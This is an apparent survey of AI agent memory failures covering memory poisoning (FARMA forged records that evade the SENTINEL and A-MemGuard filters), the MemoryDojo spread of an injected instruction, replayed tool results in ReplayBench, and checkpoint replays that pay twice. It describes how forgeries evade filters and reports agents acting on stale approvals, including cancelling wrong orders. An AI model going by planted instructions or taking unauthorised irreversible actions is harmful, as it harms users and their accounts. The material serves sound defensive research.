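The attacker needs repeated write access to the agent's memory and must be able to label each record as the agent's own verified work. A provenance check that trusts these labels accepts the forgeries.

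The researchers tried the attack on three simulated agents, with 50 trials for each combination of agent, model and defence. A trial counted as a success only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and unsafely after the attack. The defence A-MemGuard compares new records with groups of existing ones and removes those that differ from the majority. SENTINEL is the paper's own defence.

| Agent's task | Models | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
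|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing patient records | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answering questions | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping online | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 38% | 0% |

A keyword filter made no difference because the forged records avoid suspicious words such as "skip". For patient records, A-MemGuard also failed when a language model judged the records.

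The attack worked best on the agent that imported records, which had to choose between checking the data and importing it directly. Its prompt contained no competing evidence. The attack succeeded about half the time against both the question-answering agent, which could read two relevant passages, and the shopping agent, which could compare three products. The tasks differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that even a long false precedent has less influence when the prompt also contains direct evidence.

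These results don't show how much the repetition contributed, because every reported success rate includes all ten additional records. The paper says that the first three records sometimes succeed alone but are unreliable, and it gives no figures for them. The comparison with A-MemGuard may also have favored the attack. The safe runs started with an empty memory, and the paper mentions no genuine records in the attacked memory, so the forged records may never have been outnumbered by genuine ones. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

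FARMA is evidence about duplication, specifically about records that support one another. Its content is false from the start, so it doesn't test pure replay.

Genuine records could create a similar impression. Suppose the team published ten versions between March and June, each with one approval, and the agent saved a record of every decision. All ten records are true and describe separate events, but they follow from the same rule, which ended in June. They show how often the team used the rule, but no number of them would show that it still applies in September. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, explicitly saving even one decision based on a revoked policy led later agents to take the forbidden action in most runs.

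### Defences that look for something unusual

SENTINEL examines records before they enter memory. Four of its five layers check for keywords, origins and known patterns. In the test on patient records, the FARMA attack always succeeded against those four layers together, but never succeeded against the fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, on its own.

The guard gives each record a score from 0 to 1 on five signs of forgery and rejects the record if the average is above 0.5. It looks for these signs:

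- An outside source has supplied something that reads like the agent's own reasoning.
- The record claims more past cases than the store contains.
- It uses many stock phrases about established practice.
- It claims a perfect result over a large number of cases.
- It opens in the style of a decision log.

The check on the number of past cases is the most closely related to duplication, but it depends on the guard being in place from the beginning. FARMA's later records cite the number of forgeries already saved. If the guard has rejected those forgeries, the claimed number is too high and the check detects it. If they entered the store before the developer installed the guard, the number would look correct, so a count of records can't replace evidence that each remembered action took place.

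SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine records. But its list of stock phrases came from FARMA's templates, so the main test used wording that was already on the list. When the researchers tested an attacker who knew SENTINEL's patterns and rephrased the forgeries, SENTINEL gave no significant protection. They suggest that a language model could assess what each record means, though these checks would be slower and more expensive.

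Neither approach is designed for copies of a genuine record. SENTINEL looks for signs of forgery, and a genuine decision saved ten times need not show any. A-MemGuard removes outliers, and copies of an old rule can become the majority. A filter that Gao and colleagues tested makes the difficulty especially clear. It scores how new a record looks compared with trusted memory:

score = 0.55 × share of new words + 0.25 × new addresses or domains + 0.20 × suspicious external markers

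The filter rejects a record if its score is above 0.68. If trusted memory already contains the original, a verbatim copy has no new words, addresses or domains, so its score can't exceed 0.20 and the filter always accepts it. Filters of this kind treat familiar records as safer, but a duplicate is a problem because the store already contains it. Detecting duplicates requires a comparison that flags close matches for further checking.

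### One memory in several places

Some memory systems save one observation in several forms, and a search may return more than one of them, so an attacker doesn't have to write the copies.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single malicious instruction through five memory systems. They added it once to the result of a tool call, for example the text of an email that the agent read. The agent carried out ordinary tasks in later sessions and updated its memory after each one. The benchmark contains 155 such task sequences, covering office work, travel, banking and team chat.

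In one run with the memory system Letta, the instruction was stored after the first session both in a core block, a short text that Letta always shows the agent, and in a passage in its searchable archive. Before session 20, the core block was still the first memory the agent received. The limit k applies to Letta's searches but not to its core blocks, so an outdated rule in a core block would stay in view even if newer records filled all the search results. Deleting the archived passage wouldn't remove the copy in the core block.

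Links can also retrieve a record that the search did not select. The system Memora extracts short facts from each session and links them to the original session text. In one case, its search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the malicious instruction. Memora then followed their links and added seven original texts, one of which contained it. A filter that examined only the 12 facts would have missed the instruction. The release agent could have the same problem if a harmless fact about the March release linked to the conversation in which the team lead announced the one-reviewer rule.

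Not every stored copy reaches the model. Graphiti kept the exact instruction in its record of a session, but in a run the researchers inspected, the facts its search returned did not include it. Across the main tests with the original wording, Graphiti returned some form of the instruction in 33% of later sessions, compared with 90% for A-MEM, which searches notes that contain much of the session's text. The number of stored copies is therefore a poor measure of risk unless the developer also knows which ones the search can return.

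Long histories weakened the effect, as Gao and colleagues also found. When the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations, all five systems returned the instruction less often. The rate fell most in Letta, from 56% of later sessions to 8%, and the agent never acted on the instruction. The researchers suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core blocks. In the other four systems, the agent still sometimes carried out the instruction in later tasks.

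### Remembering, repeating and storing again

Ordinary use can also create copies, through a loop with four steps:

1. A search returns the one-reviewer rule, and the application puts it in the prompt.
2. The agent repeats it in its reply, for example, "One approval is enough, so I have published the release."
3. The memory layer reads the conversation and extracts facts worth keeping.
4. It stores the agent's sentence as a new record, perhaps with today's date.

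At the next release, the search can return both records. Mem0's add-only extraction allows this loop because it also stores what the agent says. According to Yang and colleagues, Mem0 may add nothing if an extracted fact is a duplicate. But the agent will often reword the rule, and a check for identical text would miss the reworded copies.

The loop can strengthen the current rule as well as the old one, and a simple model shows how chance could decide between them. Suppose the store starts with one record of each rule. At each release, the agent follows a rule with a probability equal to that rule's share of the records, and the memory layer then adds one more record of the rule it followed. After the first release, the rule that the agent followed has two of the three records, so the agent will follow it again with a probability of two thirds. The chance that the agent follows the old rule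 four times in a row is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

Without the loop, the probability would be 1/16. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. It favours neither rule, but it makes an early chance lead last. In practice, the old rule would often start ahead, because the agent may have been repeating it since March. If the old rule starts with four records and the new rule with one, the agent has an 80% chance of following the old rule at the next release. Real models don't choose in exact proportion to the number of records, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how often it occurs.

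Keeping recalled memories out of the text that the memory system processes did not stop the malicious instruction from spreading in MemoryDojo. After each session, MemoryDojo gives the memory system the task, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. When an agent acted on the instruction, its action and reply became part of the session, and the memory system stored them.

The researchers traced the instruction's sources each time a search returned it. The table shows how often at least one source was a record created or rewritten after the first session, and how often the agent carried out the instruction after a search had returned it. A language model produced the improved wording by revising the instruction over several rounds of tests.

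| Memory system | Later record involved, original wording | Later record involved, improved wording | Agent acted, original wording | Agent acted, improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 40% | 63% | 23% | 47% |
| Graphiti | 18% | 37% | 23% | 30% |
| Letta | 23% | 54% | 24% | 64% |
| Mem0 | 22% | 46% | 14% | 29% |
| Memora | 38% | 52% | 24% | 32% |

In all five systems, the instruction spread more and the agent obeyed it more often when the wording improved. Yang and colleagues suggest that several memories with the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the extra copies could be a result of the obedience rather than its cause. A more persuasive instruction would make the agent act more often, and each action would leave another record. An experiment would have to keep the wording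 fixed and vary only the number of copies to separate the two explanations.

These tests also used an instruction that asks the agent to do something. An outdated fact might spread more slowly, because the agent has less reason to mention it in unrelated tasks. The one-reviewer rule falls somewhere between the two, since the agent would restate it at every release.

A memory store can fill quickly with poor records even without an attacker. In *mem0-vigil-recall*, jamebobob (2026) describes running a modified version of Mem0 for a personal agent for 32 days, from February to March 2026. A small language model extracted the memories for the first 20 days and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last 12. The store grew to 10,134 entries, or more than 300 a day, and an audit of all of them classified 97.8% as junk, leaving about 220 useful entries. The audit counted several categories of junk, so its total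 doesn't measure duplication or show that recalled memories were stored again as new ones.

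## Old tool results delivered to the wrong task or at the wrong time

Memory records also include the results of tool calls, such as the status of an order, the approval of a document or the outcome of a test run. An agent usually acts on such a result soon after it arrives. But the software around the agent often keeps the result longer, and may later deliver it to another task, or to the same task after circumstances have changed. The agent may then cancel the wrong order or pay an invoice twice, even though the result is genuine.

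### How a result gets separated from its call

A tool may take minutes to answer, and the agent, the tool or the network between them may fail in the meantime. Developers therefore add components that store results or repeat calls:

- **Queues** hold results until a program collects them. Many queues deliver a message again if the program doesn't confirm it in time, so one result can arrive twice.
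- **Caches** save a result so that a later request can use it without calling the tool again.
- **Retries** repeat a call that seems to have failed. If the first call succeeded and only its answer was late, the tool may act twice.
- **Checkpoints** often include earlier tool results, which the agent reads as part of its present situation when it resumes.

Suppose the release agent runs the tests for version 4.1, and the test service reports that they all passed. If a queue delivers that report again while the agent is preparing version 4.2, the agent may publish a version that nobody has tested.

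In *Agent with Checkpointer Reusing Tool Results in Continuing Conversations*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer describes a similar problem in an assistant that answers questions from documents. When the first question was about one company and the second about another, the assistant answered the second with documents about the first company, or found nothing. After the developer stopped using the automatic checkpoints and removed old tool results from the history, the assistant ran a new search every time. The thread doesn't establish whether the software returned a saved result or the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, wrongly treated the documents it already had as the right ones.

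### Valid in one context and not in another

Zhi and colleagues call this problem misbinding. A result's context consists of the task, the state of the outside world and the point that the task has reached. If r is a result and C is a context, B(r, C) is 1 when the agent can correctly use r in C, and 0 when it can't. A tool call in context C₁ produces r, and the software later delivers r in context C₂. Misbinding occurs when the agent uses r there although

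B(r, C₁) = 1 and B(r, C₂) = 0

In the paper's example, one task is to look up the status of order 1837, and another is to cancel order 2941. The status of order 1837 arrives in the cancellation task. The agent treats it as evidence for that task and cancels order 1837.

An old tool result is the same in its original context and in the wrong one, so a check has to compare it with the context where the agent is about to use it, much as a bank compares a nonce it receives with the one it issued.

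### How ReplayBench tests misbinding

Zhi and colleagues built ReplayBench, a benchmark with 19 scenarios that include email, payments, prescriptions, software releases and smart homes. In each trial, a first task runs normally and gets a genuine tool result. The benchmark stores this result, then delivers it unchanged when a second task, or a later stage of the same task, is due to receive a result. All actions take place in a simulated environment.

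The benchmark covers four types of failure, shown here with the file-sharing scenario.

| Failure | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Wrong object | An approval to share report-north, during a task about report-south |
| Stale context | An approval to share report-north, after someone has revoked it |
| Repeated effect | An approval to share report-north, after the agent has already shared it |
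| Wrong order | An approval to share report-north, after a cancellation |

The result can arrive from a database used for crash recovery, from a queue, or from a saved session that the agent resumes. The researchers built simple versions of these routes themselves, so the benchmark measures what happens after a misdelivery, not how often real products misdeliver results.

A separate program examines the simulated environment after each trial. The main measure is

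final-state error rate = trials that end in a wrong state ÷ valid trials

A trial is not valid if the model's provider blocked the request or the model returned nothing. The benchmark also records whether the result reached the agent, whether the agent attempted a wrong action and whether the tool accepted that action, so readers can see where a failure began.

### How often agents acted on the wrong result

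The main test used wrong-object failures, with ten trials for each of the 168 combinations of eight models, three agent frameworks and seven scenarios. The mean final-state error rate was 0.649, and all ten trials ended in error for 64 of the combinations.

The mean varied widely by model, from 0.019 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.219 for Qwen3.8-Max to 0.943 for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 0.967 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other four models ranged from 0.610 to 0.876. The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation and the framework for less than 1%, although the framework mattered in some combinations. For example, Gemini-3.8-Flash never failed on email with LlamaIndex but always failed with the OpenAI Agents SDK. The result nearly always reached the agent, and the tools accepted most wrong actions, so the outcome depended mainly on the model's decision.

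The instructions may have raised the error rates. In the email prompt printed in the paper, the user asks the agent to check attachment B first, but the prompt also allows the agent to act on an approved object that is already visible while this check is still running. An agent that sent attachment A was therefore partly following instructions. This doesn't explain the large differences between models, but error rates may be lower in applications whose prompts don't give this permission.

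The paper also reports a mean error rate of 0.989 for the full benchmark, but this figure covers only GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex, not all eight models. The benchmark has 228 combinations of 19 scenarios, four types of failure and three routes. The error rate was 1.00 in every combination that tested stale context, repeated effects or wrong order, which made up three quarters of the total. For wrong-object failures, the mean was 0.954.

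Other models also did badly when the result named the right object. The researchers tested the three remaining failure types in the file-sharing scenario, using all eight models in each of three frameworks. The error rate was 1.00 in 22 of the 24 model-framework combinations for stale context, and in 21 of 24 for each of the other two types. Qwen3.8-Max had made no wrong-object errors in this scenario, but it failed every time on the other three types. Claude Opus 5 must also have failed every time in at least one of its nine combinations of framework and failure type, because there were only eight exceptions across all models.

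A model can catch a wrong-object failure by comparing names. In the other three types the names match, so the model needs information about what has happened since the tool produced the result. Error rates of exactly 1.00 in so many combinations suggest that the agents had little or no such information. If so, the error rates are stronger evidence that agents need a check outside the model than that the model overlooked information it had.

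Ten trials also give only a rough estimate for any one combination. When the researchers ran 30 trials with GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex, the error rate rose from 0.80 to 0.93 for email and from 0.70 to 0.87 for file sharing. For Qwen3.8-Max on file sharing, it rose from 0 to 0.07. The gap between high and low rates remained, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. For example, error rates for the three delivery routes with GPT-5.5 ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, which is not enough evidence to rank the routes.

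### What helped the model notice

Zhi and colleagues then tested whether extra information would help GPT-5.5 reject a misplaced approval in the file-sharing scenario. In one test, they added fields for the result's age, the period in which it was produced, and its version number. For very old results, the error rate was 1.00 without these fields and 0.60 with them. For newer results, which were also approvals for the wrong file, it was 1.00 either way.

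The benefit is uncertain because, with ten trials in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. The age field also contained the text "high_stale", a plainer warning than most real metadata would contain, and the model still acted in six of ten trials. Including years helped much more with Murshed's factual questions, but those prompts also contained the current record, so the model only had to choose the later one.

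An explicit notice that the earlier authorisation had been revoked worked better, reducing the error rate from 1.00 to 0.20 (p < 0.001). In one of the remaining failures, the model shared the file without mentioning the revocation. Changing the file's state without announcing a revocation had no effect.

The similarity of the two tasks mattered in one scenario but not in the other. GPT-5.5 never sent an email attachment based on the result of an unrelated calendar check, but in every trial it shared a file based on the approval of a payee.

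The researchers also compared replay with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent reads. To the same misplaced result, they added a field with an instruction to ignore the user's task and act on the wrong object. Each cell gives the error rate with LlamaIndex, first for email and then for file sharing.

| Model | Replayed result | Same result with an injected instruction |
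|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.20 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made many errors when given the misplaced approval alone, but none when it came with an injected instruction. The instruction seems to have made the models more cautious. In one email trial, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it, checked the correct attachment again and sent nothing. The instruction was crude, and a subtler one might have worked better. Still, a developer can't infer from a model's resistance to injection that it will also reject a genuine result from the wrong task.

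### Three checks outside the model

The model did not reliably detect misplaced results even with help, so Zhi and colleagues added checks to the tool gateway, the software that relays an agent's tool calls and their results. They tested three checks separately.

| Check | What the gateway keeps | When it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Call-ID binding | The ID of the call that is waiting for a result | Before the agent sees the result, if the result has a different call ID |
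| One-shot ticket | A single-use ticket for each result, tied to one session | When the agent tries to act with a used ticket or one from another session |
| World-state epoch | A counter for each object, which rises after a revocation, a completed action or a cancellation | When the agent tries to act on a result whose number differs from the object's current number |

Suppose the approval to share report-north carries the number 7. Sharing the file raises the file's counter to 8. If a queue then delivers the approval again, the agent may try to share the file a second time, but the gateway compares 7 with 8 and refuses.

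A simpler check, object-ID matching, would allow the second attempt because the result and the task both refer to the same object, report-north. The check keeps no record that the agent has already shared the file. In the researchers' test, it stopped wrong-object failures but allowed the repeated action every time. It also allowed the forbidden action in all ten trials for stale context and for wrong order.

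The researchers tested the three main checks with GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex in five conditions: wrong-object failures in email, and all four failures in file sharing. Error rates were between 0.70 and 1.00 without a check, and zero with any one of the three. With tickets and epochs, the model still attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, so the improvement came from the gateway blocking those attempts.

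These checks are ordinary code, which should treat identical cases identically, so more trials of the same five conditions would add little. Untested cases matter more. An epoch counter works only if every relevant change reaches the gateway. If the team changes its release rule in a meeting and nobody updates the counter, a result based on the old rule still has a matching number. The paper's description of epochs also doesn't explain why the gateway rejected actions that used an approval for report-north in a task about report-south. Such an approval could still be current, so its number should match. The gateway probably makes some further comparison.

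None of the checks blocked a legitimate action, but the agent always obtained a fresh result before that action. The test therefore doesn't show how the checks treat an agent that crashes, resumes the same task and properly uses a result it had already received. Recovery systems exist for such cases, but a strict call-ID check might reject the saved result unless the system also restores the pending call.

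### Faults in real software

Zhi and colleagues cite two faults that show how results or saved state can reach the wrong context. One of them, CVE-2026-25536, affected the TypeScript software development kit for the Model Context Protocol. GitHub's advisory, *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (2026), describes two related problems.

The first problem arose when a server used one connection object, called a transport, for several clients at once. The transport kept a list matching each request number to the client waiting for the answer. Because the kit's standard client numbers its messages from 0, two clients could easily use the same number. The second client's request then overwrote the first client's entry, and the server sent the answer to the wrong client. The second problem arose when several connections shared one server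 object. Progress messages, and sometimes final answers, could then go to the wrong client.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the kit as affected and rates the severity as high (7.1). Version 1.26.0 stops with an error if a developer reuses these objects unsafely. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), older versions of the mcp-handler package also exposed the fault because they accepted the faulty kit. Concurrent clients could then share tool results and login information.

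In this case the server sent new answers to the wrong client rather than replaying old ones, but the error exposes a weakness in any check that compares call IDs. Both clients could be waiting for an answer to request 0, so the misdirected answer would have the expected ID. These checks need IDs that are unique across all clients and sessions.

The other fault is described in LangGraph.js issue 2040, a production report from March 2026. One agent object handled several conversations at once, and checkpoint data from one conversation contaminated another. Zhi and colleagues note that the contamination affected later tool calls.

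*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists several similar bugs that developers have since fixed. In the OctoBot project, runs shared a storage slot for the thread ID, so a person's valid approval of one run could resume a different one. In TradingAgents, an agent could resume from a checkpoint made for a differently structured workflow.

### Actions repeated after a restored checkpoint

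Restoring a checkpoint can't undo a payment or recall an email. *ACRFence* describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent creates a reference number, and the bank makes the payment. The agent then requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls, and the service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the payment again with a new reference number, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

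The researchers tested this with Claude Code, running the Qwen3-32B model, and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten runs without one. They also tested a single-use approval that reappeared in the agent's restored state. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

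Moving the checkpoint from after an action to before it doesn't by itself make recovery safe. *Safe to Resume?* tested both orders in 96 workflows that sent payments or messages, or created or changed resources. Each test caused a failure between the action and the recording of it, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Recovery repeated a completed action or skipped one that had never happened in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, and in 93 when it recorded the action first. Because the failure always came at the worst moment, these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in normal use.

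Restoring a checkpoint can also attach a genuine result to the wrong object. In another attack in *Safe to Resume?*, the Hermes agent removed malicious code from a project and then ran a security scan, which passed. A malicious add-on then caused an error, and the user restored the version of the files from before the clean-up. The agent's state still contained the passing scan, which applied only to the cleaned version, so the agent released the infected files as verified.

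After an interruption, frameworks don't always behave as documented. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five of them with simple programs instead of language models, so random variation in model output couldn't affect the results. According to its documentation, LangGraph saves completed steps to avoid rerunning them. Version 1.2.9 reused them after a pause for human approval but reran a completed step after a crash. CrewAI 1.15.2 also repeated completed work, despite a similar claim.

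In LangGraph, Khan resumed a task from a saved pause for approval with the answer "yes", then returned to the same pause and answered "no". LangGraph stored the second answer but used the first again. When several processes resumed one paused task at the same time, each usually carried out the approved action, so one approval could lead to several payments even without a crash or a malicious service.

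### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but sending $500 is not. An idempotency key makes a payment idempotent. The client attaches a unique key to its request, and the service stores the key with its response. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored response instead of paying again. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposed a standard way to send these keys with web requests. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that an agent resuming from a checkpoint can duplicate actions if its steps aren't idempotent.

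The key works only if the retry reuses it. In the *ACRFence* example, the reference number served this purpose, but the agent created a new one after the restore. Setting the model's temperature to zero wouldn't guarantee the same output, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change it. The application should therefore create the key in ordinary code and save it before the payment step, or derive it from something that stays the same, such as the approval number. A key based only on the amount and the recipient would block a second $500 payment that the user wanted.

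An idempotency key also lets the service distinguish a retry, which reuses the old key, from a new request, which has a new key. Khan proves that the service cannot tell the two apart if they look identical and nothing marks the sender's intention. For example, a repeated answer to an approval might be an accidental duplicate, which should have no effect, or a deliberate request to start a new branch, which should take effect. Yadav's proof about a re-read and a revert has the same form.

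Keys don't help, however, if the outside service ignores them or has deleted its record of the old key. They also don't stop an agent from reusing an old approval for a different action, such as deleting another customer's data, because that request can have a new key. To prevent this, the service has to record which action each approval covers and whether it has been used.

For services without keys, *ACRFence* proposes a system that sits between the agent and its tools and logs each call. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the logged ones. If only details such as the reference number or the time had changed, the system would return the earlier response without repeating the action. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch. It would also warn the agent before it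 reused an approval. The researchers haven't built this system, and they note that the language model could misjudge a call or be deceived by an attacker. A key created by ordinary code avoids that risk wherever the service supports one.

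## Removing duplicates across sessions

A memory layer can use an idempotency key to recognise some repeated records, just as a payment service uses one to recognise a request it has already handled. But the same fact can also come back from another source, with a new identifier and in different words. According to Mem0's *Dream*, a post about a new clean-up feature, the median active project on the company's platform contains a few hundred memories that duplicate or contradict others.

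Deduplication involves two decisions: whether a new statement repeats a stored one, and what to do with the two records if it does.

### Four ways to detect a copy

**Event identifiers.** Chat programs and email services usually give each message an ID. If the memory layer keeps a list of the IDs it has processed, it can skip those messages when the same chat history is imported again. The IDs must come from the original program, because an import that assigns its own IDs would give each copy a new one. The list must also keep the IDs of messages whose records the store has retired, or a later import would add those messages again as new.

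An ID identifies a message rather than a fact, so this method doesn't detect the duplicate when the same rule also appears in a handbook page. Deletion can have a similar limit. In the *LEDGER* evaluation, some systems could delete only by event ID, so their delete operation removed nothing when a user described the fact to forget without giving an ID.

**A hash of the text.** A hash function turns a text into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never do, so the memory layer can look for a copy without reading every record. Developers usually normalise the text first, for example by lowercasing it and removing extra spaces. MemStrata begins with such a check. It catches a sentence that the agent copies word for word from the handbook but misses rewordings, such as Mem0's example of "prefers window seats" and "always books window seats on long-haul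 flights". When a fact changes and later changes back, the new announcement may also repeat the original wording, and a hash can't distinguish it from a copy.

In **near-duplicate matching**, the memory layer compares the words or embeddings of two texts and treats them as copies if their similarity score passes a threshold.

**Same-fact detection.** Like MemStrata, the memory layer compares values only when two statements share an entity and a relation, such as "release" and "number of reviewers needed". It therefore checks whether the statements are about the same fact before checking whether they agree, whereas a similarity score combines the two checks.

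The table shows how each method should treat four later arrivals if the store already contains "A release needs one reviewer".

| What arrives | Event ID | Text hash | Near-duplicate matching | Same-fact detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The March message, imported again | Match | Match | Match | Same fact, same value |
| The same sentence, copied from the handbook | No match | Match | Match | Same fact, same value |
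| "A single approval is enough to ship" | No match | No match | Uncertain | Same fact, same value, if extraction recognises it |
| "A release needs two reviewers" | No match | No match | Probably a match, wrongly | Same fact, different value |

### Similar wording, opposite meaning

The last two rows are a problem for any similarity threshold. One common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

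J = number of words in both texts ÷ number of words in either text

If "reviewer" and "reviewers" count as one word, the one-reviewer and two-reviewer rules share four of six distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.67. The one-reviewer rule and "A single approval is enough to ship" share only "a" out of 11 distinct words, so J = 0.09. The two rules that contradict each other therefore score as much more similar than the two that mean the same thing.

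MinHash makes this comparison fast enough for large stores. It applies many hash functions to the words of each text and keeps the smallest result from each function. For any one function, the probability that two texts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching results estimates J. MinHash therefore has the same weakness as Jaccard similarity.

Embeddings compare meaning and would probably recognise the reworded rule better, but Yadav found that they don't separate copies from contradictions either. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, the average similarity was 0.80 for duplicates and 0.81 for contradictions. With so few pairs, this small difference doesn't show that contradictions are generally closer. More importantly, the groups overlapped heavily. At every threshold, at least a third of the pairs accepted as duplicates were not duplicates. Yadav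 wanted an error rate of at most 5% for automatic updates.

A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. Pairs that Yadav labelled as suitable for merging averaged 0.94, and all 22 would have counted as duplicates at a threshold of 0.88. Dropping one record from such a pair could lose details that only that record contains.

### When later statements use short names

Detecting that two statements give the same fact depends on recognising that they refer to the same entity, and people rarely use a full name every time. Murshed used StaleBench to measure how shortened names affect detection. The first statement of each fact used the full name, such as "Marcelo Ebrard". In the harder version, later statements used a short form where one existed, such as "Ebrard". Each store overwrote the old version whenever its detector found a match.

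The detectors could make two kinds of error. A split error puts versions of one fact in separate records, so the old version remains. A merge error puts statements about different facts in the same record, so overwriting can erase a fact that never changed. The first two columns of numbers show how often the first search result gave the current value.

| Detector | Full names | Short names | Facts split, short names | Records mixing facts, short names |
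|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name matching | 0.972 | 0.169 | 89.3% | 3 |
| Embedding threshold | 0.859 | 0.513 | 55.3% | 98 |
| Approximate name matching | 0.968 | 0.714 | 13.2% | 35 |
| Name matching with a list of short names | 0.972 | 0.776 | 6.6% | 25 |
| Language model (GLM-4.6) | 0.846 | 0.459 | 52.4% | 10 |
| Perfect detector | 0.979 | 0.827 | 0% | 0 |

Exact name matching was almost perfect with full names but nearly useless with short ones, when it treated statements of the same fact as separate facts in most cases. The questions always used the full name, which usually appeared only in the oldest statement, so the search ranked an outdated version first for 80.8% of questions.

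Even with full names, the embedding threshold split 22.6% of facts and created 40 mixed records, while exact name matching split 0.4% and created two.

The language model's errors were mostly failures to recognise matches. It chose from the four most similar records. When the fact was already stored, those four included the right record 97.0% of the time with full names and 86.1% with short ones. But unlike the name-matching methods, the model had no list of names, and Murshed tested only one model with one prompt. A better-equipped model might do considerably better.

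Even the perfect detector fell to 0.827, because it only decided which records to overwrite. The search still had to match a question about "Marcelo Ebrard" with a record that said "Ebrard", so Murshed also applied name matching to the questions. This raised the score for approximate matching from 0.714 to 0.831, and the score for matching with a list of short names from 0.776 to 0.912. The first gain needed no extra data because the system already had the list of full names.

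Matching names only in the question also gave 0.831, but the store then kept every version. The top five results contained both current and outdated values for 98.3% of questions, compared with 3.4% when the system matched names at both stages. Matching at both stages is much safer because outdated records lower in the results can mislead a model.

These scores are optimistic for a working agent, partly because the list of names contained exactly the people and organisations in the questions. When Murshed expanded it from 468 entries to 2,995, approximate matching at both stages fell from about level with the perfect detector to 19.7 points below it. Comparing letters also cannot link a nickname like "VR46" to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. Nearly every name in the test had only one fact attached to it, so finding the name was usually enough. A company's store may contain dozens of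 facts about releases, and a detector would have to tell them apart by their relations.

### What to do after a match

The right response depends on whether the values agree and whether anyone will need the history.

| Response | When it fits | What happens if the match is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the new copy | It adds no information | The store loses an update or a separate fact |
| Merge the records | Each contains part of the information | The merged record may lose details or mix two facts |
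| Overwrite the old record | The value has changed and nobody needs the old one | The store loses a valid record for good |
| Keep both and mark one as superseded | The value has changed and the history matters | The search may hide a valid record, but someone can restore it |

Murshed compared the last two responses, marking and overwriting, using the same detectors. With full names and a good name matcher, both scored 0.972. Marking allows mistakes to be undone, but it kept 995 statements, about twice the 467 kept by overwriting. With the less reliable embedding threshold, marking scored slightly lower than overwriting, at 0.821 against 0.859.

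A memory layer could combine these methods in the following procedure, which is an illustration and not a tested design:

1. If the statement's event ID is on the list of processed events, stop. Otherwise, continue and add the ID to the list at the end.
2. Trace the statement to its origin. If it comes from a recalled memory, a summary or a copied page, the origin is the message or document behind it.
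3. Identify the entity and relation. If no record has the same pair, create one with the value, the first-seen date, the source and a count of one.
4. If a record has the same pair and the same value, add the new source to its list but keep its first-seen date. Increase the count only if the origin is new. If the record is retired, leave it retired unless separate evidence shows a revert.
5. If the value is new, store it as a separate record and pass both records to the check that decides which is current.

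Suppose the team lead announces the one-reviewer rule in March, a colleague copies it into the handbook, and the agent repeats it in September after recalling it. The record then lists all three sources but counts only one as independent, and it keeps the first-seen date in March. The copies therefore don't give the rule extra weight or a later date when the agent compares it with a newer rule. If a second manager had independently confirmed the rule in April, the count would be two.

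Step 2 is the hardest, because a sentence rarely shows where its author got the information. When the origin is unknown, the cautious choice is to list the source without increasing the count. This sometimes ignores a real confirmation, but it prevents double counting.

### What merging can lose

An early version of MemStrata merged similar records as it stored them, to keep the store small. In Yadav's tests, it answered 62% of 50 questions about project facts correctly, compared with 82% for the published version and 86% for ordinary similarity search. On 30 questions about long conversations, it scored 13%, while the other two each scored 30%. Yadav blames the merging, but that may explain only part of the loss, because the early version also showed the model a shortened form of each fact instead of the original sentence, which Yadav found harmful in itself. The published version keeps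 similar records separate unless they are exact copies or one replaces another.

Deduplication can also prevent an update from being saved. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that several agents can share. Before saving a statement, MemClaw compares its embedding with those of existing records and rejects the statement if it is too similar to one of them. A second check looks for contradictions by comparing entities, relations and values, but it runs only on saved statements, so a rejected update never reaches it.

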